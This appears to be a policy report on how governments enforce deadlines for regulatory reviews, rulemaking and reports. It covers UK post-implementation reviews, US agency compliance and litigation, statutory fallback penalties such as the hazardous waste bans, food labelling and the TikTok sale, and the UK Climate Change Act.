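A review of the cybersecurity rules for essential services such as energy and water led to a change in the rules. *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* required a first report by 9 May 2020, two years after they took effect instead of the usual five. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Post-Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2020) appeared that month. Officials concluded that it was too early to judge the long-term effects, but that organisations were taking steps to secure their networks. According to its guidance page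 *NIS Directive and NIS Regulations 2018*, the government asked for views in September on amendments that would carry out many of the review's recommendations. Ministers amended the regulations at the end of the year.

The second review was due by 9 May 2022, but the minister published it on 4 July, according to UK Parliament's *Second Post-Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2022). The Regulatory Policy Committee (2022) had issued its opinion on 31 May. It found the evidence good enough to support further amendments, but asked the department to make clearer which findings had shaped proposals that were already out for consultation. According to the published review, which partly answers this request, officials had based the proposals on the 2020 review and on early findings from the second. The report was eight weeks late, but its evidence had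 reached policymakers before the deadline, which a count of overdue reviews would not show.

The review of the charge for plastic carrier bags had no such influence. Shops in England had to charge 5p for a single-use bag, and the review should have informed ministers' decision on whether to raise or extend the charge. In February 2021, ministers decided to double it to 10p and include small shops. Officials completed the review three months later, in May, and the committee rated it not fit for purpose. Gibson and Kenche call this a classic failure of the system. The case would also mislead anyone who checked only whether action accompanied the review, because the department produced a review and a stronger rule within a few months, but the review came too late to have caused the decision.

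### Why nobody enforces the duty

A regulation stays in force whether or not anyone reviews it. Under the Act, it is still valid if the minister neither included a review clause nor explained its absence. Gibson and Kenche point out that a department suffers no consequence for missing a review. They think someone might be able to challenge the failure in court, but that few people have both the incentive and the money to do so.

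Companies and charities have little reason to sue over a missed review. A company that dislikes a regulation would have to pay lawyers to obtain a report from the department that made the rule, and the report might recommend keeping the rule or making it stricter. The company would do better to spend the money on lobbying for repeal. A charity that likes the regulation has no reason to want a review, because the rule stays in force without one. Campaigners have sued ministers over climate reports, but those reports cover policy for the whole economy rather than a single regulation.

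Officials have little reason to hurry either. Gibson and Kenche argue that ministers and civil servants advance by creating policies, while a review may reveal a mistake by the minister or a colleague, and that reviews are important but never urgent. Gibson wrote the paper in a personal capacity, but he leads the body that wants more reviews and so probably thinks they are worth officials' time. Even so, their account of the incentives fits the record.

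In March 2026 the technology department published its report on copyright and AI on the last day the law allowed. A month later it still owed reviews of two older sets of copyright regulations, one of them on the bodies that collect royalties for artists. Both duties were statutory and neither carried a penalty, but peers, musicians and AI companies were waiting for the report, while few people were waiting for the reviews.

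Australia has dealt with this by involving the prime minister. Its Office of Impact Analysis publishes a list of overdue reviews, and the prime minister sends messages to chase the ministers responsible. Gibson and Kenche report that departments complete close to 100% of the required reviews. Their account of the prime minister's role comes from a conversation with the head of that office. The target is easier to reach because Australia mainly requires reviews of regulations that have a substantial effect on the economy or had a poor initial assessment. Even so, Britain copied the list without the pressure from the prime minister, and the departments that ignored Gibson's letters might have been less likely to ignore letters from the prime minister.

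Another approach is to make the review a condition of something the department wants. Some British regulations after 2010 did this by combining a review with a sunset clause, which ends the regulation on a set date. The European Commission uses a milder version, under which officials should evaluate an existing law before proposing to revise it. Compliance was 72% in 2021 and almost 90% in 2022. A British rule of this kind, properly enforced, would have required ministers to review the 5p bag charge before they doubled it. However, the Commission lets officials combine the evaluation with the assessment of the new proposal, so they may have settled on a change before they study the old law. The condition also doesn't prompt a review of a regulation that no minister plans to revise.

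## How often US agencies meet deadlines set by Congress

US federal agencies meet about half of the deadlines Congress sets for them to write rules. British departments finish fewer than 40% of their regulatory reviews on time, although reviewing regulations is easier than writing them. Researchers have data on thousands of the US rulemaking deadlines, enough to study whether a deadline changes what an agency does. They know much less about deadlines for reports.

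### Counting missed deadlines

An agency usually makes a rule by publishing a proposal for public comment, then issuing a final version with the force of law. Congress may set a deadline for either stage, and agencies record these deadlines in the Unified Agenda, the government's regular public list of rules in preparation. Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (2015), a study for the think tank R Street Institute, used software to extract more than 4,320 deadlines from the list for 1995 to 2014. Nearly 3,800 of them required a proposed or final rule, and 2,684 of those had enough information to judge whether the agency met them. Agencies met 47.4% of the 2,684, including 46% of the deadlines that came directly from a new law and 51% of the rest, such as periodic updates.

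Atherley was generous to the agencies, counting temporary rules as final ones and resolving vague dates in their favour. The bigger uncertainty comes from the roughly 1,100 rule deadlines with unusable data. The share of deadlines met would be a little over 60% if agencies met all of those, and about a third if they missed them all.

Compliance also varied widely around the average. Agencies met more than 70% of 188 deadlines in 2000, but fewer than 35% of 180 in 2011. Many of the 2011 deadlines came from two huge new laws, the Affordable Care Act on health insurance and the Dodd-Frank Act on finance. Wu (2025) reports in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* that Dodd-Frank called for more than 400 rules and that agencies had written only 224 by May 2023. Congress is partly to blame. Agencies take 500 to 600 days on average to turn a proposal into a final rule, not counting the work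 on the proposal, yet Atherley found that Congress often wanted the whole process finished within two years.

Among the ten agencies with the most deadlines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the best record, meeting 64.5%. The transport, agriculture, energy, defence and homeland security departments each met around 40%. But an earlier GAO audit, which Wu cites, found that the EPA had missed its deadline for 256 of 338 actions under the Clean Air Act. The audit covered the work that followed a 1990 overhaul of the act, and some of those deadlines fell before Atherley's data begin. Anyone quoting an agency's compliance rate should therefore say which laws and years it covers.

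When agencies are late, they are often very late. Wu quotes a 2008 analysis by Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, in which agencies finished rules an average of 386 days after the deadline, or 508 days for rules the government classed as significant.

### Does a deadline produce a rule?

Even when an agency issues a rule late, the deadline may be the reason it issued the rule at all. Testing this requires comparing laws that set a deadline with laws that do not. Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, made this comparison for the Interior Department, which runs the national parks and manages public land. They found 390 laws passed between 1947 and 1987 that gave the department new power to make rules, then searched for any final rule that cited each law and that the department had proposed by 1990.

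The department had issued at least one rule under 160 of the laws (41%). Most of the laws said only that it "may" make rules, so it was not necessarily disobeying Congress when it issued none. It issued rules under 45 of the 72 laws (63%) that said it "shall" or "must", compared with 36% of the permissive ones. It left some of its mandatory duties untouched for 20 years or more.

Yackee and Yackee then estimated how much mandatory wording and deadlines each raised the chance of a rule, after allowing for other differences between the laws. The table gives their estimates in percentage points.

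| What the estimate allows for | Mandatory wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the law, such as its length and prominence | 18.5 | No clear effect |
| Also political conditions, such as divided government | 19.5 | 22 |
| Also the department's workload and budget | 22.3 | 31 |

In the middle row, a law without a deadline had about a 39% chance of producing a rule, and a law with one had about a 60% chance. The deadline multiplied the odds by 2.44. This effect is large but imprecise, because only 27 of the 390 laws had a deadline and none did before 1967. The published standard error implies a 95% range from slightly lower odds to odds about seven times as high. The result for mandatory wording is much more certain.

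Congress does not set deadlines at random, which is another reason for caution. Yackee and Yackee tried to allow for this by measuring each law's importance, for example by how often scholars cited it, but such measures are rough. They also counted any rule as a response, regardless of what it contained or how late it came.

Yackee and Yackee doubt that money was the main reason the department ignored orders to make rules, since it kept issuing optional rules while mandatory ones waited. But an optional rule might be cheap or urgent, and their own figures show that a law was less likely to produce a rule if it passed in a year when the department was proposing many others. They also suggest that the department may have been responding to a later Congress, because the members who had imposed a duty might have left by the time it came up, and their successors might not have wanted the rule.

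Two other studies look at timing across the government. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines make agencies work only modestly faster. Lavertu and Yackee (2014), in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, studied rules that agencies proposed over ten years and found that agencies were more likely to finish a rule if it had a statutory deadline. They also found more delay for these rules, but this need not contradict the first study, because they measured delay against the target date the agency had announced. For example, an agency with a legal deadline of June might announce June as its target and finish the rule in December. That rule would be six months late, but it would still come out three months before a rule with no deadline that was scheduled for the following March and finished on time.

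The first agency is better for anyone who wants the rule to exist, though companies waiting to comply might reasonably prefer the second, since they could plan around its date.

Politics also affects how well deadlines work. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers laws passed from 1995 to 2014, shows that Congress sets more deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and argues that agencies then respond to them more quickly. A deadline may therefore work best when the president already wants the rule. This fits the case of OMB's guidance on AI, which came years after Congress's deadline but within months of a president's order.

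### The cost of hurrying

An agency that is short of time may issue an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented on it. Agencies can do this if they find that waiting for comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. In August 2026 GAO reported that agencies had given such a reason for about 71% of the major interim final rules it reviewed from 2013 to 2025. That figure covers rules with and without deadlines, but Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies use the procedure more when they have a deadline.

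Courts often let agencies skip public comment when a statutory deadline is close, and some also review the rule's content less strictly. Gersen and O'Connell worry that agencies could use a deadline as an excuse to avoid unwelcome comments. But a deadline also makes it easier for opponents to get a lawsuit heard and more likely that the agency will lose.

Deadlines can also weaken the analysis behind a rule. *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*, by Porat, reviews the research on this. Patrick McLaughlin and Jerry Ellig found that the White House office that checks draft rules spends less time on those with deadlines. Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall scored about a decade of the EPA's cost-benefit studies and found higher scores when the agency and the White House had taken longer. Simple rules may need little time and little analysis, so this link doesn't prove that a later deadline would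 have improved any particular study. But it is consistent with the account of Arthur Fraas, who spent decades in the White House office. He recalled that when a court had set the date, reviewers could look at only a few large questions and were more likely to miss a problem elsewhere.

The most serious evidence comes from work by Daniel Carpenter and Justin Grimmer, described by Porat, that compared how long the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review new drugs with and without a deadline. Reviews with deadlines were faster because staff spent less time on analysis. Under deadlines, the agency was also more likely to approve drugs it should have rejected, and it put off other work to make time for these reviews.

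A full account would also count the patients who got useful drugs sooner. A drug review ends in a decision on one product, and the FDA can nearly always make that decision by the deadline, so deadline pressure affects how carefully staff review the evidence. An agency writing a rule can miss its deadline rather than rush its work. The more firmly a legislature enforces its deadlines, the more likely other agencies are to have the same problem as the FDA.

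### Suing over a missed deadline

Congress can ask for a rule without giving a date, suggest a date, set a deadline, or set a deadline with a penalty for missing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. Congress's choice affects what a court can do later. Even when a law gives no date, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to act within a reasonable time and requires courts to compel action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

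*Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) traces how judges have read those words. Judges have long been willing to order an official to make a decision, but not to say what the decision should be. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmentalists complained that the Bureau of Land Management was failing to protect wild land from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, and looking after land well is neither discrete nor precisely defined. Justice Antonin Scalia gave a rule with a statutory deadline as an example of something a court could compel.

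Lower courts disagree about whether they must order an agency to act when it misses a deadline set by Congress. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of the cases against agencies, uses a balancing test from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984). Judges ask whether the agency has taken a reasonable time, and a timetable from Congress helps to show what is reasonable. They tolerate less delay when health is at stake than when only money is. They also consider whom the delay harms and what other work the agency would have to postpone to act sooner. A delay can be unreasonable even if no one acted in bad faith.

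Under this test, an agency can break the law and still avoid a court order. In 1991 the generic drug maker Barr Laboratories showed that the FDA was missing its statutory deadline for deciding applications. The court held that a missed date "does not, alone, justify judicial intervention". An order would mainly have moved Barr ahead of other companies in the queue.

The appeals court in Denver takes a stricter view. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999) it treated a missed statutory deadline as action unlawfully withheld, which leaves the judge no discretion to excuse it. Sylvester prefers this reading because the statute names two separate wrongs, which the Washington balancing test combines. That argument from the text is persuasive, but in practice the strict approach lets whoever sues first decide what an overstretched agency works on. Eric Biber, whose work Porat discusses, distinguishes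 agencies that lack the means to finish a rule from those that have the means and choose not to. The strict approach treats both alike, while the balancing test can treat them differently, but only if judges can tell which kind of agency they face.

To sue in federal court, a person also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. The Supreme Court said in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that a general interest in seeing the government obey the law is not enough. A company that loses money while it waits for a rule can usually show such an injury. People who might one day benefit from a safety rule often can't, and it is hard to see who could have shown one from OMB's late guidance on AI. Congress is often the only party that a missed deadline harms, as Atherley points out, but courts tend to treat its disputes with the executive as political and decline to hear them.

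Wu would rather reward punctual agencies than punish late ones. If an agency met its deadline, courts would review the resulting rule less strictly, or not at all. Rules often spend years in litigation, so this could be valuable to an agency, and it would not pull staff from other work as a penalty might. Wu accepts that agencies may make worse choices when no judge will check them, and does not recommend the idea where Congress and the agency want different things, which excludes many of the worst delays. It would also not help with reporting duties, because courts hardly review reports.

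### Deadlines set by judges

When a lawsuit succeeds, the court usually sets a new deadline. Atherley found just under 600 such deadlines, and agencies met nearly 80% of them. This looks like strong evidence that agencies obey judges more than they obey Congress.

Part of the gap arises because more than 500 of the deadlines set by courts applied to the EPA and the Interior Department, which also had the best records of meeting deadlines set by Congress.

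| Agency | Congress's deadlines met | Court deadlines met |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 47% | Nearly 80% |
| EPA | 64.5% | Nearly 90% |
| Interior | 63% | 81% (Fish and Wildlife Service only) |

The difference is over 30 percentage points across agencies, but about 25 within the EPA and 18 within Interior. Agencies also miss deadlines set by judges. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which manages fisheries, met only 46% of its 26 court deadlines.

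Congress also sets its deadlines while it is passing a law, often before anyone has studied the problem, whereas a court sets one years later, frequently after asking the agency what it can manage. Atherley describes how a union and the campaign group Public Citizen asked the workplace safety agency in 1993 to limit hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical that is dangerous to inhale. Little happened, and a lawsuit in 1997 failed. In 2002 a court ordered the agency to go ahead and gave the two sides 60 days to agree on a timetable. They settled on a proposal by October 2004 and a final rule by February 2006. The agency met both dates, which it had helped to choose.

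*The Lost World of Administrative Law* (Farber and O'Connell, 2014) describes how the FDA proposed food safety rules in January 2013, exactly a year after the statutory deadline. The White House had held the drafts for about a year, although its own rules allow 120 days at most. The FDA missed other deadlines in the same law, and in April 2013 a judge ordered it to propose new deadlines that it would meet.

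Easier dates are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Agencies also miss dates they choose freely, including deadlines they write into their own regulations (Mastrodimos 2023) and targets they announce (Lavertu and Yackee). The agency had also made little progress on the chromium rule for nine years before the court stepped in, and it finished the rule within four years of the order, so the lawsuit plainly changed what it did. Atherley's figures cannot separate the effect of the judge from the effect of a realistic date, because most court deadlines come with both. A better test would compare how often agencies met dates that judges imposed over their objections with how often they met dates that the two sides negotiated.

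### Reports to Congress

These counts cover only rules. Yackee and Yackee deliberately left out laws that asked the Interior Department only for a report, and Atherley says information about Congress's other requests to agencies is worse than information about rule deadlines. Overworked committee staff keep track of these requests, and there is no central public record. Atherley proposed a small congressional office to log each request and check whether the agency had answered.

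Courts usually refuse to enforce reporting duties, even though a missing report would seem to pass the Supreme Court's test easily, since it is a discrete thing that the law requires. Hardly anyone can show an injury from a report that Congress did not receive, and judges regard the matter as one for Congress. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Hodel* (1988), a case about offshore oil leasing, the appeals court in Washington declined to judge whether the interior secretary's report to Congress was good enough, because Congress had asked for the report and could decide for itself.

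Congress can respond to an unsatisfactory report by holding a hearing, cutting a budget or writing a stricter law. Citizens have no comparable remedy unless the statute gives the public a right to sue. The same will probably be true of the Pentagon's report on advanced AI, due in January 2027.

Someone has to check whether a report contains what the law requires, and GAO sometimes does this for Congress. In January 2026 it found that a Coast Guard report had arrived about a year late, with only five of its eleven required elements complete. Counting missed deadlines would have shown the lateness but not the incomplete content, which was the more serious failure. GAO could check the content because Congress had listed each required element.

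## Deadlines with an automatic consequence in hazardous waste, food labelling and TikTok

Congress has occasionally given an agency's deadline an automatic consequence by including in the statute a fallback rule that applies if the agency is late. It did so for the EPA in 1984 and for the FDA in 1990, and both agencies produced most of their rules on time or within two months. In 2024 it set a deadline with a similar automatic consequence for TikTok's Chinese owner, which gave up control of its American business a year late because the president declined to enforce the law.

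### How a fallback changes the pay-offs

Suppose again that a legislature orders a ministry to write rules by 1 June 2028 on testing AI models for pathogen risks. Following the rules would cost developers $10 million. Lobbying for delay would cost them $2 million and would succeed. The table compares three versions of the law, using invented numbers. The developers' figures are costs in millions of dollars, and the ministry's are rough scores for effort and blame.

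| | No fallback | No new models until rules exist | The ministry's draft becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, if the rules are on time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Developers, if they lobby and the rules are late | 2 | 102 | 16 |
| Ministry, if the rules are on time | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministry, if the rules are late | 1 | 20 | 1 |

Without a fallback, the ministry and the developers both do better if the rules are late. The ban makes both better off if the rules are on time, so developers have a reason to send the ministry their data and stop obstructing it. The third version puts pressure only on the developers. The draft would cost them $14 million because it lacks corrections they could have won in the final rules, but the ministry may be happy with its own draft.

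A harsh fallback can work even if most people expect the legislature to relent. If developers think the ban has a probability *p* of taking effect, they lose 2 + 100*p* on average by delaying, which exceeds 10 once *p* passes 8%. The ministry's threshold is about 11%. But a harsher fallback also puts the legislature under more pressure to relent, so *p* will probably fall as the penalty rises.

Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, calls a harsh fallback a "penalty default". The term comes from contract law, where Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner used it for standard terms that the parties would not want, which push them to negotiate their own and reveal what they know. Karkkainen points out that some fallbacks don't penalise anyone in government. Under some permit laws, for instance, an applicant automatically gets the permit if the agency hasn't decided by the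 deadline, so an agency that doesn't care about the outcome can avoid the work by letting the deadline pass.

### Bans on burying hazardous waste

By 1984 Congress had lost patience with the EPA, which had done little for a decade to set standards for disposing of hazardous waste. Factories were putting solvents, acids and metals into landfills and ponds that could leak into groundwater. *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* prohibited land disposal of these wastes unless companies first treated them to standards that the EPA would write. The prohibition took effect in stages.

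| Wastes | Date | Fallback if the EPA had set no standard |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban on land disposal |
| The "California list", including liquids with high levels of cyanide, heavy metals or acid | 8 July 1987 | Ban on land disposal |
| First third of the remaining wastes, starting with the most hazardous | 8 August 1988 | Landfills and ponds still allowed, with conditions, until May 1990 |
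| Second third | 8 June 1989 | The same |
| Last third | 8 May 1990 | Ban on land disposal, which also covered anything left over from the first two thirds |

Officials called the weaker fallback for the first two thirds the "soft hammer". A factory could still use a landfill or pond if the site met technical requirements and the factory certified that it had no practical alternative. The "hard hammer" of May 1990 allowed no such exception and could have left many factories with nowhere legal to put their waste.

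Karkkainen reports that the EPA finished on time for every category, despite its earlier "abysmal record of inaction". This is slightly too generous, because the agency's rules of 1988 and 1989 left some wastes in the first two groups without standards. The soft hammer applied to those wastes until the agency dealt with them in 1990. According to the legal article *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, the last set of standards appeared in print on 1 June 1990, more than three weeks after the hard hammer's date. Agencies often sign a rule some weeks before the government prints it, which probably explains the gap. The EPA therefore let the soft hammer take effect in some cases but made a strong effort to avoid the hard hammer.

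The same amendments also set deadlines with no automatic consequence, and the EPA did much worse at meeting them. After 1984, it had six months to set a treatment standard whenever it classified a new waste as hazardous. It missed these deadlines, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued. The agency then agreed to a court-supervised timetable, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. That lawsuit and another led to four more rounds of rules between 1991 and 1998.

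This comparison is useful because the agency, the statute and the type of rule were the same, but the deadlines differed in length as well as in consequence. The EPA had between two and five and a half years for the wastes with a fallback, while the six-month deadline without one was probably too short for any agency to meet.

*Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) cites a 1986 case about the same amendments, where the judge counted at least 44 deadlines. The EPA was going to be 16 months late with its rules on hazardous waste storage tanks, which had no fallback either, and the judge called the delay "highly irresponsible". By contrast, the EPA issued its rules for small producers of hazardous waste a week before a fallback was due to take effect in March 1986. By Atherley's count, federal agencies met about half of their ordinary statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2014.

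Some of this work would have happened without the fallback. The EPA (1984) stated on the day President Reagan signed the amendments that it had already begun work on banning wastes that could not go safely into the ground. Given its record over the previous decade, though, the agency seems very unlikely to have covered every existing hazardous waste by 1990 without the fallback.

Karkkainen argues that the fallback also gave the waste disposal industry a strong reason to give the EPA the information it needed and not to obstruct its work. He cites a study by Matthew Zinn, which found that the threat of a ban led regulated companies to advocate regulation, because they wanted milder rules in place before the deadline.

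### Food labels and the draft that became law

In the 1980s American food labels carried inconsistent nutrition information and some dubious health claims. A report published by the National Academies blamed the FDA for weak enforcement and the White House budget office, OMB, for not acting on proposed rules. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 8 November 1990, gave the FDA 24 months to write final rules on nutrition labels and on claims about nutrients and health. If the agency missed the deadline, its proposed rules would become final unchanged.

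The FDA published most of its proposals in November 1991. Over the next year it reviewed more than 40,000 comments, held three public hearings and worked on final rules in more than 20 proceedings. The deadline passed on 8 November 1992 with no final rules, and the proposals became law.

The FDA's *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993) attributes the delay to circumstances outside the agency's control. The Agriculture Department, which regulates meat and poultry labels, had resisted the FDA's format. President Bush settled the dispute in the FDA's favour, and on 2 December the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, announced an agreement on a single format for almost all processed foods (HHS's *Labeling for Processed Foods* (1992)). On 6 January 1993, 59 days after the deadline, the FDA revoked the automatic rules and published its own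 final ones.

Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that the fallback pressured the FDA to settle the main issues and considerably strengthened it against both the food industry and other parts of the executive branch. The deadline applied to the FDA, but the FDA wanted to overhaul food labels, and if its opponents held up the final rules, its own draft would take effect. So the fallback in the third column of the table is useful when the agency wants to act and others are in its way. A reluctant agency could have published a weak draft and let it become law.

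How much time the fallback saved is uncertain, because the FDA had begun its own reform of food labels in 1989, before the act passed, and Magill examined only one law. But two years looks fast for that many comments and proceedings, since an agency usually needs well over a year to turn a single proposal into a final rule.

The rules also seem to have been good. The FDA said that public comments had exposed real problems in its proposals and that the final versions were much better. Agencies tend to praise their own work, but these rules created the "Nutrition Facts" panel, which the FDA did not substantially redesign until 2016. If the FDA had let the fallback stand, companies would have had to follow a draft that the agency itself considered defective.

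Congress used the same device in the Dietary Supplement Act of 1992, which required final rules on supplement labels by the end of 1993. Two weeks before the deadline, an FDA official said the agency "fully intends" to meet it, according to the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet.

### Lawsuits against the finished rule

An agency that issues a rule on time may still lose it in court. Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, argues that this risk is now the best reason to write fallbacks into law. A trade association loses little by suing over an ordinary rule, because if the court strikes it down, industry returns to having no rule. If a strict fallback would replace the rule, the association has to consider whether winning would leave its members worse off.

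Lipton compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the first of which concerned mortgages. Congress wrote strict standards into the statute, including a duty on lenders to check that borrowers could repay. It gave the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 18 months from its opening to issue rules before many of those standards took effect automatically. Lenders responded with data and detailed arguments, warning, for example, that the bureau's proposed treatment of upfront fees would make small loans harder to get. The bureau refused to exempt small loans but adjusted the fee limits for them. No lawsuits followed, and mortgage groups later urged the Supreme Court to protect the rules, warning of "catastrophic consequences" without them.

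The second part concerned the fees that shops pay when a customer uses a debit card. Congress told the Federal Reserve to keep these fees "reasonable and proportional" to cost but set no figure. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage, possibly because it feared a lawsuit from the banks. Lawsuits over the cap began in 2011. A federal judge in North Dakota struck it down in 2025, and the case is on appeal.

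The comparison only partly supports Lipton's argument. Mortgage lenders had just helped to cause a financial crisis and were in a poor position to fight. The debit card lawsuits came from shops that wanted a lower cap, not from banks. A fallback gives the advantage in court to whoever prefers it to the agency's rule. If the statute had contained a fallback of 10 cents, the banks would have had less reason to sue over the agency's 21-cent cap, but the shops would have had more.

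A fallback also lapses once the agency issues a rule, however lenient. In 2009 Congress required late fees on credit cards to be reasonable and proportional, and it let the Federal Reserve set an amount that would count as acceptable. The Federal Reserve chose $25 for a first late payment and $35 for later ones. Apparently every card company now bases its fees on those figures, adjusted for inflation, and Lipton takes this as a sign that the statute alone would be stricter. Congress can address this by limiting how far an agency may depart from the fallback, but members would have to agree on the limit.

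That difficulty may explain why fallbacks are rare. Legislators often delegate a question to an agency because they cannot agree on the answer, and a fallback requires them to agree on at least a rough answer. Lipton replies that a fallback can be a single crude number, and that legislators who dislike it can truthfully say the agency is free to change it.

### TikTok's deadline

In April 2024 Congress set a deadline for a company instead of an agency. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's US business. Without a sale, app stores and hosting companies could not lawfully distribute or support TikTok in the US after that date. They risked fines of up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of around $850 billion for TikTok's roughly 170 million American users. The president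 could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only after certifying to Congress that a sale was making significant progress and that binding agreements were in place.

ByteDance didn't sell TikTok and instead challenged the law as a violation of free speech. On 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The justices accepted that Congress had a strong interest in stopping China from collecting data on so many Americans, and that requiring a sale was a suitable way to do it.

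TikTok shut down in the US on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. The Biden administration, with one day left in office, had said it would leave enforcement to its successor. Donald Trump promised to delay the ban, and TikTok came back within a day. On 20 January, hours after taking office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. His order did not rely on the extension in the statute, which was unavailable because there was no binding agreement for a sale.

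Trump postponed enforcement again with orders in April, June and September. The attorney general wrote to companies such as Apple and Google that they had broken no law and that the government was giving up any claims against them. On 25 September Trump approved the outline of a deal, and the deal closed on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the deadline. A new joint venture took over the US app. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX each hold 15% of the venture.

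ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the act treats an app as under foreign control. The act also forbade a continuing operational relationship, including cooperation on the algorithm that chooses what users see. ByteDance's side still runs parts of the business, such as advertising and online shopping, and the new venture retrains an algorithm that ByteDance developed. It is doubtful that this arrangement meets the act's terms, but the act lets the president decide.

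The TikTok sale came late and only partly achieved the law's purpose, but the law probably caused it. Trump had tried to force a sale by executive order in 2020, and courts had blocked him. ByteDance gave up control only after Congress had legislated and the Supreme Court had rejected its legal challenge. The law also gave Trump leverage, because he could threaten to let the ban take effect, although he had weakened that threat by repeatedly suspending the ban.

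### Who has to carry out the threat

TikTok's owner had good reason to doubt that the fallback would be enforced. The commitment made by Schelling's house buyer had a similar weakness, because the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. In TikTok's case the third party was the president, who wanted to save the app and could leave the fallback unenforced without anyone's permission.

Apple and Google had the most to lose and took the law more seriously. They kept TikTok out of their app stores until 13 February, more than three weeks after Trump's first order, and restored it only after receiving the attorney general's assurances. A president's promise not to sue does not bind the next president, and the fines could have ruined the companies. So even a fallback that the government refuses to enforce may have some effect on cautious companies.

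The hazardous waste and food-labelling laws depended less on the executive than the TikTok law did. The food-labelling proposals could become law without any enforcement, and officials could avoid this only by issuing other rules first. The waste ban needed enforcement, but citizens could sue anyone who broke it, so a local campaign group could take a landfill operator to court even if the EPA was lenient. The waste ban's first stages also took effect in 1986 and 1987, years before the hardest deadlines, so companies could see that Congress was serious. Only the attorney general could enforce the TikTok law, so one official's decision was enough to suspend it.

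### Crude fallbacks and hurried rules

A total ban on land disposal would have been a bad permanent policy, since some treated waste can safely go into the ground, so Congress included exceptions. The EPA could postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste, and could give more time to a company that had a contract to build a treatment plant. A company could also keep using a site if it showed that the waste would not migrate. These exceptions applied only when someone produced evidence, so they reduced the harm a crude rule could do without releasing the EPA from its duty to write standards.

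The TikTok law allowed only one extension, on conditions that ByteDance had not come close to meeting. Trump postponed enforcement for a year in all, so he might have ignored even the most generous limit that Congress could plausibly have set.

An agency can quickly fix crude automatic rules, as the FDA did with food labelling. The FDA worried that companies would print labels to match the automatic rules and then have to print them again, so it revoked those rules without another round of public comment. It argued that the public had already commented on the replacements. It also postponed the main labelling duties until May 1994 to spare companies undue hardship.

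The evidence on rushed rules is more mixed. A waste company challenged the EPA's May 1990 standards, and the court ruled that the agency had to address other hazardous constituents that might remain in some treated wastes. The EPA was still issuing rules to fix this and related problems in 1998. Haste may have contributed, although the agency had five and a half years to write the standards and its mistake was about what the statute required. The FDA had less time, but it still changed its proposals in many respects in response to comments.

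According to Lipton's summary, one drawback Magill identifies is that a fallback pulls staff and money away from an agency's other duties. The EPA's record fits this concern. While it was writing standards to avoid the bans on existing wastes, it was missing its six-month deadlines for new ones, and both jobs needed people who understood waste treatment. Part of the difference between its records on existing and new wastes may therefore come from staff moving to the deadlines backed by a ban, and attaching a ban to every deadline would not add staff.

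## The UK Climate Change Act, its independent adviser and the courts

If the government misses a target under the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008, it must write another report, but there is no automatic consequence like the American ban on burying hazardous waste. Campaigners have still twice persuaded the High Court that ministers had broken the law in planning how to meet the targets, and ministers had to produce a new plan each time. The campaigners could do this mainly because the Act ties its reporting duties to numerical targets.

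### The target and the yearly cycle

Section 1 of the Act requires the energy secretary to ensure that the UK's net greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 are at least 100% below their 1990 level. "Net" means after subtracting what forests and other sinks absorb. In 2019, Parliament raised the target from 80% to 100%. The Act also created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts that advises on the targets and checks progress towards them.

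| Section | Who | Duty | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Energy secretary | Set a "carbon budget", a cap on net emissions over five years, and keep within it | About 12 years ahead |
| 13 | Energy secretary | Prepare policies for meeting the budgets | Continuously |
| 14 | Energy secretary | Report those policies to Parliament | "As soon as is reasonably practicable" after setting a budget |
| 36 | Climate Change Committee | Report on progress and on whether the government is likely to meet the budgets | Every year, by the end of June |
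| 37 | Government | Reply to the committee | Every year, by 15 October |
| 19 | Energy secretary | Report on how to make up for the excess | After exceeding a budget |

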